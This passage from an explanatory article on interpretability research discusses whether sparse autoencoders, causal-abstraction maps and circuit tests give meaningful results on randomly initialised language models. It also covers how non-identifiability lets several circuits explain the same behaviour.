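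- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received fresh random noise as its embedding each time it appeared

Each feature was scored using a language model, which first wrote a short explanation based on the texts that activated the feature most. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The results for 100 features from each SAE were summarised as an AUC, which is 0.5 for a useless explanation.

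In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and all three random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The control had trained weights but no stable link between a word and its embedding, whereas the untrained random networks had that link. The score therefore depended much more on the link than on training. In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

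A feature can be easy to describe and score well even though it only detects a piece of text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a fully randomised version, another responded to "Stark" in the city name Starkville, the name of a lighting company and Tony Stark. One feature in the trained model was more general and responded to phrases about economic development.

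Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. The entropy is zero if a feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some of the trained model's features responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations. The meaningless control also had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality.

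The interpretability score also did not reflect other differences. On Pythia-1b, the researchers trained a smaller SAE, with twice as many features as activations instead of 64 times as many, and four features active at once instead of 32. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse but got similar interpretability scores.

The random features may come from the structure of language. Most words are absent from most texts, so suppose that an activation x is a combination of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

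Wx = (WD)z

The same few entries of z are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE could still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small simulations. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

The finding comes from one family of models, and the researchers repeated the measurements with different random seeds only for the smallest one. Earlier work that they cite found a clear gap between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games. The networks whose noise matched the trained weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained original did, especially in the size of the SAE's activations. Some differences between a trained network and its untrained original may therefore come from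 the scale of the weights rather than from anything the network learned.

### Interventions on random networks

Researchers often intervene on a network to find out what information it uses, but random networks can also pass some of these tests. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow and learns an alignment map, which specifies where the activations hold each of the algorithm's variables. For example, an algorithm for completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" might have a variable for the name that appears twice. The researcher runs the network on two such sentences, copies the activations that supposedly hold this variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

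Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must have activations that produce it. The map can then identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's result and select activations that produce the right answer, so in effect the map runs the algorithm, rather than the network.

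In experiments, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models for the task of completing sentences with the right name. They also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On a different task, accuracy on random networks was over 80%.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, but they found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training. A comparison between trained and random networks could therefore score each network by the complexity of the simplest map that succeeds, instead of by the accuracy of a very flexible map.

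Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that are supposed to produce one behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposed three tests for a candidate circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with that of the full model.
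- Minimality: removing any one connection from the circuit should change its performance significantly.

A minimality test on several connections needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If the equivalence test's null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model perform equally well, a small sample makes a bad circuit more likely to pass. Méloux and colleagues consider these tests the closest existing example of the practice they recommend.

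### Two circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues regard beating random networks as a weak requirement. They think the deeper problem is non-identifiability, where the available data cannot single out one explanation. Their simplest example is a network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

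Suppose a researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking that the output is still correct. Nodes A and B each pass alone, and they also pass together. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie. More data would not help, because all three circuits predict the output perfectly. Comparing them with random networks would not help either, because the network computes the correct output through either node.

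More varied interventions distinguish between the circuits. The table shows the real network's output and each circuit's predicted output when the researcher forces one node to a fixed value. Forcing a node that a circuit does not contain has no effect on that circuit's prediction.

| Intervention | Real output | A alone predicts | B alone predicts | A and B predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
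| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right every time. The kind of intervention matters more in a network with three copies of X, where seven circuits predict the normal output perfectly. Setting one node at a time to 0 rules out only the three single-node circuits. Setting each node to 1 instead rules out all six circuits that omit a node. Researchers often switch components off, which is the less informative choice in this example.

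Méloux and colleagues give a general definition of identifiability. A researcher specifies which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest average error. Adding questions can reduce, but cannot increase, the number of explanations that answer every question correctly.

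The first version of the paper called non-identifiability the common root cause of the field's failures. The latest version separates it from three other problems. Estimates can vary by chance or lack a correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best admissible explanation can fit badly. And researchers can measure one thing but make a claim about another, as when they take a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept. The demonstration with 300 film-review sentences is not an example of non-identifiability, because it combines uncorrected chance results with this last mistake.

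The revised version also distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. The first arises with probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where many different models can fit the same activations. Restricting which explanations are allowed reduces this problem. The second arises with interventions, because a network can have several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as A and B are, and researchers need better interventions to tell them apart. Switching off an important component of a language model sometimes changes little because other components compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect.

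It is less clear how much this undermines existing work. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks, but nobody can search a large language model exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues knew in advance which interventions would separate A from B, and they say finding such interventions in larger networks is an open problem. Some of the conflict comes from how researchers word their claims. It is true that A is enough to produce the output and that B is too. These claims become incompatible only when each researcher claims to have found the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

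### What success on a random network means

A method can give plausible results on random networks and still be accurate. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their evidence is a reason not to treat the average interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found something the network learned.

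How much the random baseline matters depends on the claim. Suppose a company uses a probe to flag private information in messages. It needs the probe to work on new messages, regardless of whether the information comes from training or straight from the words. If the probe did equally well on random networks, the company would learn mainly that a simpler classifier based on word counts might be enough. A researcher who claims that training taught the network to recognise private information needs to show that the probe does better on the trained network than on random ones. Showing that the network uses this information when it writes an answer requires interventions, preferably ones that fail on random networks.

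Researchers do not always state which claim they are making. Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared explainable machine learning to applied statistics and criticized papers for rarely discussing how explanations relate to people's intuitive questions about the world.

A comparison with random networks can also understate what a network has learned. If random networks already score 92% on a task, the trained network can lead by at most eight percentage points, even if it solves the task in a completely different way. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the tokens alone. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their token embeddings have the same average. A probe on that average cannot distinguish them, which leaves more room for the trained layers to improve the score.
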